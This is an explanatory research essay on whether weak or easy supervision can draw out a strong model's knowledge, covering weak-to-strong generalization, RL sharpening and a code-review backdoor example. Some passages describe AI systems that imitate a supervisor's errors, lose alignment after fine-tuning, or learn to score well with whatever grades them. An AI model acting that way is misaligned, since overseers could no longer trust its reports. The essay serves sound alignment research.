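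The experiments used three open base models, none of which scored above 29.6 percent on GSM8K before adaptation. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, and IFEval tests whether answers obey checkable instructions, such as using only lowercase.

| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kB) | 78.4% |
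| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 kB) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 MB) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) | 58.4% |

The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the Python script for the prompt methods takes up 3,704 bits by itself. If the program in the first result was also a prompt, the compressed prompt accounted for just 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. These models were pretrained on tens of terabytes of text, so the second premise has strong support for grade-school arithmetic.

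The 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 is only an upper limit, and probably a loose one, so it is weaker evidence against the elicitation argument than it looks. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up about that much space, so the best-scoring program evidently stored the whole fine-tuned model. But the full set of training problems takes up only about 30 million bits, less than 4 megabytes, and a program that stored those problems and repeated the training should produce much the same model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a related point about earlier work that compressed the effect of fine-tuning to one bit per weight. For a three-billion-weight model, that is still a hundred times the size of the data that produced the change.

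They also measured the same models after post-training and found that programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further improvement. They interpret this as post-training having made the knowledge from pretraining easy to reach. However, SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K also rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, higher than any program they tried had taken the base model. Between the two versions, the developers had trained SmolLM3 on a further 3.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and then on 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data that included material based on GSM8K's training problems, so some of the 24-point gain may well have come from teaching the model something new.

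### A short pointer can be hard to find

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the final program, not whatever it took to find it. An adapter's length therefore leaves out the correct answers used to train it. They trained the GSM8K adapters on 395,000 problems with answers. For IFEval, they had a larger post-trained model write ten answers to each of 15,000 requests, and kept the answers that passed an automatic check.

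This omission matters a great deal for the elicitation argument. A six-digit safe combination holds only about twenty bits, but a thief who doesn't know it may have to try all million possibilities. Given enough time, that search would succeed, because the door opens when the combination is right. In these experiments, researchers can likewise check each prompt against an answer key. The million-line program has no answer key, so even if a 654-bit prompt that makes the model report the truth exists, the owner could try it without learning that it worked.

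A supervisor who selects programs by how well they match the supervisor's own labels can end up with a human simulator, no matter how short the truthful program is. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only tasks with answer keys, where matching the labels is the same as being truthful.

The prompts are more encouraging in this respect than the adapters, because one prompt method used a hand-written explanation and two examples, and a supervisor could hope to get two examples right even in a difficult field. Results on GSM8K can't show whether two easy examples would bring out the right answers to hard questions, because its problems are all of roughly one kind.

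If a small amount of information is enough to align a model, a small amount can also undo that alignment. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, aligned models and then fine-tuned them on other data, which reversed the alignment. When they trained the models on the alignment data again, the wanted behaviour returned faster than it had first appeared. This fits the view that such training changes which behaviour a model produces most readily without removing the alternatives. Developers therefore cannot assume that an aligned model will stay aligned after further fine-tuning, especially since fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour well outside that task.

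### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Researchers have also tested the hypothesis by trying to teach a model new facts during fine-tuning. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues sorted factual questions by whether a model already seemed to know the answers, then fine-tuned it on mixtures containing different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it became more likely to answer other questions falsely, including ones it had previously got right. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the view that models acquire facts mostly in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts.

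The false answers probably arise because each unfamiliar fact trains the model to state something it has no grounds for, and the habit spreads. The same could happen in the code review. If a supervisor labels a program "backdoor" and the model cannot detect the backdoor, training rewards the model for making an accusation without evidence. To avoid this, the supervisor would need to know which backdoors the model can detect. Labeling more carefully wouldn't help, because the label is already correct.

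Later work has mostly agreed that forcing in new knowledge during fine-tuning is risky. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that it makes a model less consistent and more likely to make things up. But the paper's own experiments complicate the idea that fine-tuning is superficial. Zhao, Gong and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of several models layer by layer, where each layer is one stage of the model's computation. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the two versions' internal representations were almost the same, with a similarity above 0.98 out of 1, until they diverged in the last layers.

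That pattern suggests a change to how the model expresses itself. But when Zhao and colleagues trained only some of the layers, training the middle ones worked best. It reached 37.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 28 percent for adapters on every layer, while training only the top or bottom fifth made results worse. The layers that ordinary fine-tuning changes most are therefore not the ones where changes help most. A small change in the middle of a model can affect the answer it reaches as well as the wording.

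### Can reinforcement learning create new ability?

Facts are a favourable case for the hypothesis, since a model can't work out from first principles whom someone married. But it might get better at reasoning through practice if it receives reliable feedback on whether it has succeeded. Programs that learned Go by reinforcement learning discovered strategies of their own and surpassed the best human players. Developers now train language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming, using a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

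Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *q* on each independent attempt, then its chance of at least one success is

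pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt, the usual measure, while shrinking the set of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 2 percent of the time, and after training solve one of them 80 percent of the time and the other never. Its average on a single attempt rises from 2 to 40 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99 percent chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only the first.

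Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, in open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but their base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's working on the hardest grade-school problems it solved and found sound reasoning for 24 out of 25, so lucky guesses did not explain the result. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which means it might have generated them itself.

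Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled model solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given. So post-training can teach a model new things if there is a better teacher, but a model that knows more than anyone who could train it has no such teacher.

The finding that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing ability partly supports the elicitation argument. If the training only sharpens, the ability came from pretraining, but the sharpening still relied on ground truth. A model that produces one right solution in a thousand attempts can't necessarily identify it. Picking it out takes about ten bits of information per problem, from a person or program that can recognise a correct answer. In this training the checker supplies that information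 thousands of times, but the code review has no checker.

Some researchers dispute the finding. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if it continues for long enough. They call this method ProRL. In the same year, Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued that models learn new skills by combining old ones. That would matter for a code-reviewing model that represents each ingredient of a backdoor but has never combined them. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), proposes a compromise in which training sharpens what the base model can already do and may unlock new behaviour close to the limit of its competence.

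That limit might matter because, under a common training method, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. The method favours attempts that score above the average for their group, and failed attempts all score the same. With a success rate of one in a thousand and groups of eight, every attempt in a group fails more than 99 percent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way round this, which is to find problems just beyond the model's reach, add a little guidance from a teacher on some of them so that a few attempts succeed, and then use reinforcement learning to build on those successes. At 256 attempts, the resulting models improved more consistently than models trained in the ordinary way. Reinforcement learning could therefore consolidate a new ability, though it needed a teacher to introduce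 that ability first.

### What the 2026 experiments found

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they had started from, on physics and mathematics, to see where the improvement comes from. Each model had to answer within a token limit, and Yang divides each trained model's gain in score into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer in time, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Because eight failures can be bad luck, Yang subtracts the same quantity calculated with the two models swapped.

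Leaving reach aside, suppose the starting model finishes 60 percent of its attempts and is right in half of those, for a score of 30 percent. After training, it finishes 90 percent and is right in 60 percent of those, for a score of 54 percent. Of the 24-point gain, finishing accounts for (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.6, or 18 points, and reliability for 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 6 points.

When the length limit was tight, finishing more attempts accounted for 82 percent of the change. For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model already finished nearly every attempt within the limit used in training. Reliability on physics rose for all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while reach never rose by more than 2.1 points on any set of problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Only five held up. In most of the others, the starting model solved the problem when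 given more attempts. In a separate check on problems that the starting model sometimes solved, language models compared right and wrong solutions and identified 26 decisive steps. All 26 also appeared in the starting model's attempts, though it often stated the right step and then failed to carry it through.

Yang also tried to add knowledge by giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical set-up of problems that it almost never solved. This changed the model during training but did not clearly help on new problems. That is some evidence against the hope that a little guidance is enough, though the run was small. Yang's definition of reach is also strict, since a problem that the starting model never solved counts as changed behaviour if even one of the eight attempts ran out of space. More importantly for the elicitation argument, the starting models had already been through post-training,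 including distillation that widened what they could do. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning added few new solutions, but do not show that the models' existing abilities came from pretraining.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, started from a base model, Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning raised its score on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then generated solutions with the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed. Replacing only about 4 percent of the tokens in this way raised the base model's score to 18.4 percent, which is 90.5 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. This figure is analogous to the performance gap recovered in experiments with weak labels.

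In a solution of average length, 4 percent is about 250 tokens, and the trained model had to run throughout to choose them, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds very little. A better test of whether training supplies only a small pointer is to look for the same gain without using the trained model. Making the base model begin every solution with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its score to 13.2 percent, about a third of the full gain. Simple rules did not recover the rest. The trained model often writes "Wait" and checks its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points cut its score to 4.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may have improved the model's ability to recognize when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, training added something closer to a skill than to a format.

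Zhang and colleagues also tested literal sharpening. They sampled the base model's solutions with each solution's probability raised to the fourth power, which made likely solutions much more likely. This recovered between 18 and 27 percent of the gain from training for three models on an easier mathematics benchmark, but brought no consistent improvement on AIME. Yet given 256 attempts, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of the AIME problems, 61.6 and 61.4 percent. So the base model could reach about as many solutions as the trained one, but simple methods of drawing them out mostly failed. They say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning creates reasoning that was unavailable before.

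### If important knowledge arises after pretraining

On balance, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning, as researchers have applied it to open models, mostly makes existing abilities reliable. But the models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would give a model abilities that its base model lacks, and suggested that acting in an environment over many steps might provide experience not found in any text. For example, a model that spent months attacking and defending real software could plausibly learn things about backdoors that nobody has written down.

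The basic elicitation argument would still hold. It requires the model to have the knowledge before alignment training begins, whichever earlier stage it came from. A developer could teach a model to find backdoors by rewarding it for finding planted ones, and then try to get it to report the others.

The argument would lose some of its support, however. Burns and colleagues assume that a base model has no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive, but this assumption would not cover knowledge the model gains later. People would be trying to elicit the truth from a model that had learned by pursuing rewards, and so had practice at getting high scores from whatever graded it. Knowledge from text is also linked to human words, which is a large part of why a prompt of a few dozen bytes can select it, while what a model learns from rewards may match no phrase that a supervisor would think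 to use. The case for alignment by default would also weaken, since it relies on norms absorbed from human writing, and later rewards could come to shape more of what the model does.

A developer who has kept the base model can check whether it already had an ability, at least for problems with known answers. They can give it several hundred attempts at each problem, with the same output length limit as the finished model. If it never produces a solution that the finished model finds reliably, the ability probably arose in later training. In that case, experiments showing how little it takes to elicit knowledge from the base model are poor evidence about how much it would take to elicit this ability.

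## Training on weak or easy labels

Even if a base model has an ability, someone has to supply the information that selects it. The elicitation argument's third premise is that a supervisor who lacks the knowledge can supply that information. In the code review, the supervisor could label every program and get some wrong, or label only the short and simple ones and get them right. Researchers have tested both approaches.

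### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues could not supervise a superhuman model in 2023, so they made the supervisor weaker instead. A small model took the place of the human, which meant that the researchers had the right answers even though the supervisor did not. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. For each task they took three steps:

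1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of the data. This weak supervisor then labelled the other half, with mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a larger base model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels and tested it on new questions.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score served as the ceiling, meaning everything the student could do on the task.

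The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor judges 60 percent of programs correctly, the student 72 percent, and a student trained on correct verdicts 90 percent. The gap is 30 points and the student has gained 12, so the PGR is 12/30, or 40 percent. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that reached the ceiling would have 100 percent.

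The researchers tried 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling. The language tasks covered ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects, all turned into yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best first move. In reward modelling, the task closest to real alignment training, it had to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, using data OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

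On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on the labels of a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess, students recovered more than 40 percent of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but recovery fell as the student grew and was near zero for the smallest supervisors. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10 percent and almost never more than 20. Burns and colleagues did not explain why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks, and concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

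They also tried bridging a wide gap between the weak labelling model and the strong model in several small steps, with each model labelling data for the next larger one. This helped on chess, where small gaps had been much easier to bridge than large ones. It made little difference on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

### What the student could do before training

PGR doesn't account for how well the strong model performed before it was trained on the weak labels. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, argue that weak supervision succeeds only if the student ends up better than it was without supervision. By that standard, some of the chess students failed, because training on a much weaker supervisor's labels left them worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

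The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. In one experiment from *Trust Functions*, a teacher with one billion parameters averaged 43.1 percent on five multiple-choice benchmarks. A student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8 percent before fine-tuning, 74.7 percent after training on a random selection of the teacher's labels, and 81.2 percent after training on correct labels. Measured from the teacher's score, the student's PGR is 83 percent, but it would have been 81 percent without any training. Measured from the untrained student's score, the weak labels recovered only 12 percent of the gain from correct labels.

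The 2023 language results probably reflect some of this effect. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as full fine-tuning on many of the tasks. This supports the elicitation argument in general, because five examples are a very small pointer, but it also means that a high PGR on these tasks is only weak evidence that flawed labels make good pointers.

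### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label, including when the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues added a second term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. Let *g*(*x*) be the supervisor's probability that program *x* contains a backdoor, and *s*(*x*) the student's. Training then reduces

*L* = (1 − α) · CE(*s*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) + α · CE(*s*(*x*), *ŝ*(*x*)).

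CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when its two arguments are equal. The term *ŝ*(*x*) is the student's own answer rounded to yes or no, so it is 1 if *s*(*x*) is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty for departing from a blended label, (1 − α)*g*(*x*) + α*ŝ*(*x*). Suppose the supervisor gives a program a 0.3 probability of containing a backdoor, while the student gives it 0.8, so that *ŝ*(*x*) is 1. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student's probability down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's probability slightly. With α at 0.5, the blended label is 0.65, so training lowers the student's probability but keeps it above 0.5.

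The supervisor's labels matter most early in training, when α is small and the student is still learning what the task is. As α grows, the student's own predictions count for more. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it, perhaps because they had less knowledge of their own to draw on.

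This method makes a student that starts out confidently wrong even more confident in its errors. It also requires an estimate of how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they set the threshold to count exactly half of each batch of examples as "yes". For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share of "yes" answers from the supervisor's labels, but that estimate would be too low if the supervisor missed many backdoors.

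### How far students copied their supervisors

A student that always answered correctly would agree with a supervisor who is right 70 percent of the time on exactly 70 percent of yes-or-no questions. Any agreement beyond that means the student has copied some mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement under plain fine-tuning was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy. With the confidence loss, agreement in a few cases fell below the student's own accuracy, meaning those students gave the correct answer more often than they gave the supervisor's answer.

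Copying increased during training. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 points of PGR in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

More recent theory also suggests that a supervisor can provide too many labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that when a student fits a linear model to its supervisor's labels, its gain over the supervisor is largest at an intermediate number of labels. The paper cites a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found the same pattern in language models, where adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually removed the gain even when the student was much larger. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in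 Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a milder limit for its own setting, in which the student improves early and then plateaus at a level set by the noise in the supervisor's labels.

Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the student's final activations to test how salient the right concepts were in the model. With correct labels, a probe on the base model averaged 72 percent accuracy on a set of language tasks, against 82 percent for full fine-tuning. The probe's accuracy rose to 78 percent when they fine-tuned the student on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones. So training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though the student's own answers still included many of the supervisor's errors. Training the probe still requires some correct labels.

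Salience can also be increased without labels. In reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and candidate replies, without the human rankings. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same training. Adding ideal stopping raised it to between 30 and 40 percent. But some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student could have learned from the text what good answers look like.

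### Two reasons the results may flatter the argument

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and the case they care about, and both probably make that case look easier than it is.

The first concerns imitation. Their students had never been trained to predict the output of small language models, so the supervisor's errors were unfamiliar and fairly hard to copy. A future model will have read a great deal of human writing and is likely to be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones. When the supervisor's verdict was included in the prompt, plain fine-tuning recovered almost none of the performance gap. The confidence loss did little better, with an average PGR of about 5 percent and large variation between tasks, compared with about 80 percent when the verdict was left out.

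The second is what they call pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining text probably included questions and answers much like those in the tests, written by people who knew the subject. GPT-4's, for example, very likely included science questions similar to those in one of the benchmarks. The students were therefore recovering an ability that people had demonstrated in that text. No human-written text demonstrates superhuman ability, so a model that acquired it would have to represent it without examples, and it might be harder to draw out.

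One small experiment addresses the second difference. The researchers took image models that had learned from pictures without category labels and trained a simple classifier on top of each, using labels from AlexNet, an older and weaker system that was right 56.6 percent of the time. One student reached 60.7 percent against a ceiling of 63.7 (a PGR of 58 percent), and a stronger one reached 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9 (a PGR of 42 percent). So weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model has never seen anyone express, though here the stronger student recovered a smaller share of the gap. The experiment has no bearing on imitation, because an image model has no particular familiarity with AlexNet's mistakes.

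### Random and systematic mistakes

How well a student does depends more on whether the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern the student can learn than on the supervisor's accuracy, which is a poor predictor.

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 programs and gets 800 right. Two hundred of the programs have backdoors spread over several files. The student has two candidate concepts: "contains a backdoor", which is correct for every program, and "contains a backdoor within one file", which is wrong about those 200. In one case, the supervisor's mistakes are random, so each label has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. In the other, the supervisor misses the backdoors in exactly the 200 programs where they are spread over several files.

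| Concept | Labels it matches, random mistakes | Labels it matches, systematic mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a backdoor | about 800 | 800 |
| Contains a backdoor within one file | about 680 | 1,000 |

If the mistakes are random, the narrower concept matches 80 percent of the labels on the 800 programs it gets right and 20 percent on the other 200, or about 680 in total. The true concept matches about 120 more, and with ten times as many programs it would match about 1,200 more. If the mistakes are systematic, the true concept matches 200 fewer labels than the narrower one, and with ten times as many programs it would match 2,000 fewer.

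Averaging explains the difference. If a student treats 25 similar programs alike and each label independently has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, the majority label will be wrong in about 0.04 percent of such groups. But if all 25 programs have spread-out backdoors, which the supervisor always misses, the majority label will always be wrong.

Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake on science questions. In one version, the supervisor was a classifier that could use only some of the student's internal features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly and hardly improved on it. In another, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were no more accurate than that supervisor's, and the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the first supervisor's labels, the student removed those errors but kept the systematic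 ones, so it recovered only to about that supervisor's original accuracy.

They also made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. In one set, the wrong labels were all on the longest questions. PGR varied greatly between the sets, and students learned simple patterns such as length much faster than they learned a weak model's ordinary errors.

Theorists have since proposed explanations of when a student avoids copying its teacher's mistakes. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) summarises two of them. The student improves on its teacher when it can't reproduce the mistakes without doing worse overall, or when it can represent only a small part of them. Neither condition seems safe to rely on when the supervisors are human, because a model trained on human text can presumably represent their mistakes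 very well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned weak model can pass its misalignment to the student too.

### A proof that weak labels can be enough

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a weak supervisor can bring out a strong model's knowledge. In their example, the strong model should learn to answer like a pirate from Falcon-7B while keeping its own facts. Falcon-7B can talk like a pirate but gets facts wrong. For instance, it says in pirate style that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when Paul Newman did.

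In the mathematical version, the strong model contains several concepts and gives each a starting weight π<sub>*k*</sub>. Concept *k* has a vector β<sub>*k*</sub>, and its expected answer to question *x* is β<sub>*k*</sub>·*x*. People want the concept marked *. The supervisor answers with a distorted version of it, and the overlap *c* between the distorted and true vectors is between 0 and 1.

The first result is negative. Suppose people fine-tune the student on the supervisor's labels, with a strength η that holds it close to its starting point. If *B*<sub>sup</sub> is the supervisor's squared bias and *B*<sub>stu</sub> is the untrained student's, the expected error is at least

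*B*<sub>sup</sub> / (1 + η)² + η²*B*<sub>stu</sub> / (1 + η)²,

plus a third term that is never negative. With η = 0 the student inherits all of the supervisor's bias, and with a very large η it keeps nearly all of its own. At η = 1 it has at least a quarter of each. No setting removes both.

The positive result comes from using the labels differently. People put *m* of the supervisor's answers in the strong model's prompt as examples, ask the model to answer the training questions afresh, and then fine-tune it on these refined answers. If there are *n* of them, the error is at most a constant multiple of

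*d*σ² / *n* + Σ<sub>*k*≠*</sub> (π<sub>*k*</sub> / π<sub>*</sub>) *e*<sup>−*m*ρ</sup>, where ρ = *c*² / 36σ².

Here *d* is the number of input dimensions and σ² is the noise in the strong model's answers. The first term shrinks as the model produces more refined answers. The second term is the weight left on wrong concepts, and it shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer. A supervisor with an overlap of 0.5 needs four times as many examples as one with an overlap of 1, because ρ depends on the square of *c*. If the supervisor's mistakes are random rather than biased, ρ has a different formula, but the weight on wrong concepts still disappears.

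The proof needs four assumptions:

- The strong model already contains the right concept. If π<sub>*</sub> were zero, the bound would be infinite.
- The supervisor is aiming at the right concept and merely carries it out badly.
- The supervisor's distorted vector has no overlap with any of the strong model's other concepts.
- The model treats the examples in its prompt as independent and updates its weights by Bayes' rule. Somerstep and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption.

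The first assumption is also the elicitation argument's first premise, and other proofs rely on it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2026)*, for example, assumes that pretraining has already given the strong model the directions that matter for the task. The third assumption is the most doubtful when the supervisors are human. It holds in the pirate example, because confusing John Wayne with Paul Newman does not make an answer sound like another persona. But if "would alarm a human reviewer" is one of the strong model's concepts, a reviewer's labels may well overlap with it more than with "contains a backdoor". The same mathematics then implies that training would move the model towards the wrong concept exponentially fast.

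The experiments broadly followed the theory. After being fine-tuned directly on Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5 responded to a request for words that rhyme with "instruct" with pirate talk and no rhymes, though the original model could easily answer it. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Somerstep and colleagues had GPT-4o score GPT-4o-mini's answers from 1 to 10 after training with Llama-2-7B as the supervisor. Refinement scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style, while training through an intermediate model scored 3.8 and 8.4. A rough substitute for the confidence loss scored 7.9 for content but only 2.4 for style, so that student had learned little from its supervisor. In mathematics, refined labels improved GPT-3.5 while raw weak labels often made it worse, but GPT-4o-mini gained little from either.

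Some of the same researchers reach a less optimistic conclusion in a follow-up paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025). Using more general assumptions, they show that both direct training and refinement leave an error that more data can't remove. With refinement, the model can infer the wrong mixture of concepts from the weak examples and carry that mistake into its new answers. They describe a procedure that reaches the right answer in the limit, but it's idealised, and they don't expect it to be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

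### Easy questions with correct labels

A supervisor can avoid systematic mistakes by labelling only what they understand. In the earlier example, this means leaving out every program with a backdoor spread over several files. Both concepts then fit the remaining labels equally well, which is an improvement because the labels no longer favour the wrong one. The outcome depends on which concept the model applies to hard programs without guidance from the labels.

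In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from primary-school science to university-level subjects. The models often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard questions. This held for seven measures of difficulty, six of them based on human judgements such as school grade. Hase and colleagues suggest that collecting easy data can be better even when the main goal is to answer hard questions, because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes.

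*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun et al., 2024) found more mixed results in mathematics. A model that wrote solutions lost accuracy when trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, and vice versa. Reward models, which only judge solutions, generalised better. This difference favours the code review, where the model judges a program that someone else wrote.

Burns and colleagues found a limit to training on easy examples in chess, where puzzles are rated for difficulty by how well people do on them. Training on easy puzzles improved the models' average performance, often even on considerably harder puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, the fine-tuned models did no better than models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. All of the training labels were correct, so the supervisor's mistakes can't explain the lack of improvement.

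Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, made a more detailed test. They took the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty with a method from educational testing. In that method, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>),

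which is 50 percent when the two are equal. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and in some cases a model ended up worse than it had been before fine-tuning.

Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues may come from how finely each group divided the questions by difficulty. Kordi and colleagues point out that earlier work often used coarse splits, such as easy versus hard. An average over all the hard questions can hide a failure on the hardest ones.

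The two groups also mostly used different measures of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that on most datasets, human measures of difficulty correlated little or not at all with difficulty for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty on one mathematics benchmark, and on several other benchmarks longer answers went with slightly easier questions. The weak correlation could help a human supervisor, because if the questions people find easy are spread across the model's whole range of difficulty, labelling them would also cover some that are hard for the model. But every question in these benchmarks has a known answer, so the result may not extend to a million-line program that nobody can check.

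### Recovery in 2026

Correct labels on easy material can also help filter out flawed labels on hard material. *Trust Functions* trains a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activations, whether the teacher's answer is right. The network learns from a dataset with known answers, then scores the teacher's labels on a related dataset without them. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

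On general-knowledge questions, the filtered labels worked almost as well as correct ones. In one case the teacher averaged only 52.6 percent accuracy, but 98 percent of the labels the network kept were right. The 13-billion-parameter student scored 74.7 percent with randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9 percent with filtered ones, and 81.2 percent with correct ones. Filtered labels did significantly worse than correct ones in only two of eight teacher-student pairs.

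In mathematics, where the student was trained with reinforcement learning, filtering mattered much less. A teacher that solved about 4 percent of AIME problems supervised a student that solved 18.9 percent before training. Randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's score to 26.0 percent, filtered ones to 26.6 and correct ones to 27.4, so most of the improvement evidently did not depend on careful selection.

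The method needs correct labels from a related dataset, and it worked less well when the task changed form, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. More seriously for human supervision, the method reads the teacher's activations, which can't be done with a human reviewer. The nearest substitute is probably the reviewer's confidence, but in the experiment with the 13-billion-parameter student, choosing the labels the teacher was most confident about raised accuracy only to 75.1 percent.

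The largest recent improvement came from having AI systems search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion in predicting which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 97 percent.

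That figure needs some caution because the copies could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. They never saw the correct labels, but they used scores calculated from those labels to decide which methods to keep. A supervisor without ground truth couldn't run the same search but could apply a finished method to a new problem, so it matters more whether the methods transfer. The best one also worked on mathematics and code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's own untrained answers, which the method relied on, were much weaker.

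Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of human judgements of helpfulness. The method estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and corrects those labels using the strong model's own preferences. It had reached a PGR of 78 percent on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only half a point, within the noise, because the base model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they failed to draw those preferences out because they only asked the model to choose between A and B, without letting it reason first.

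## Drawing out knowledge without labels

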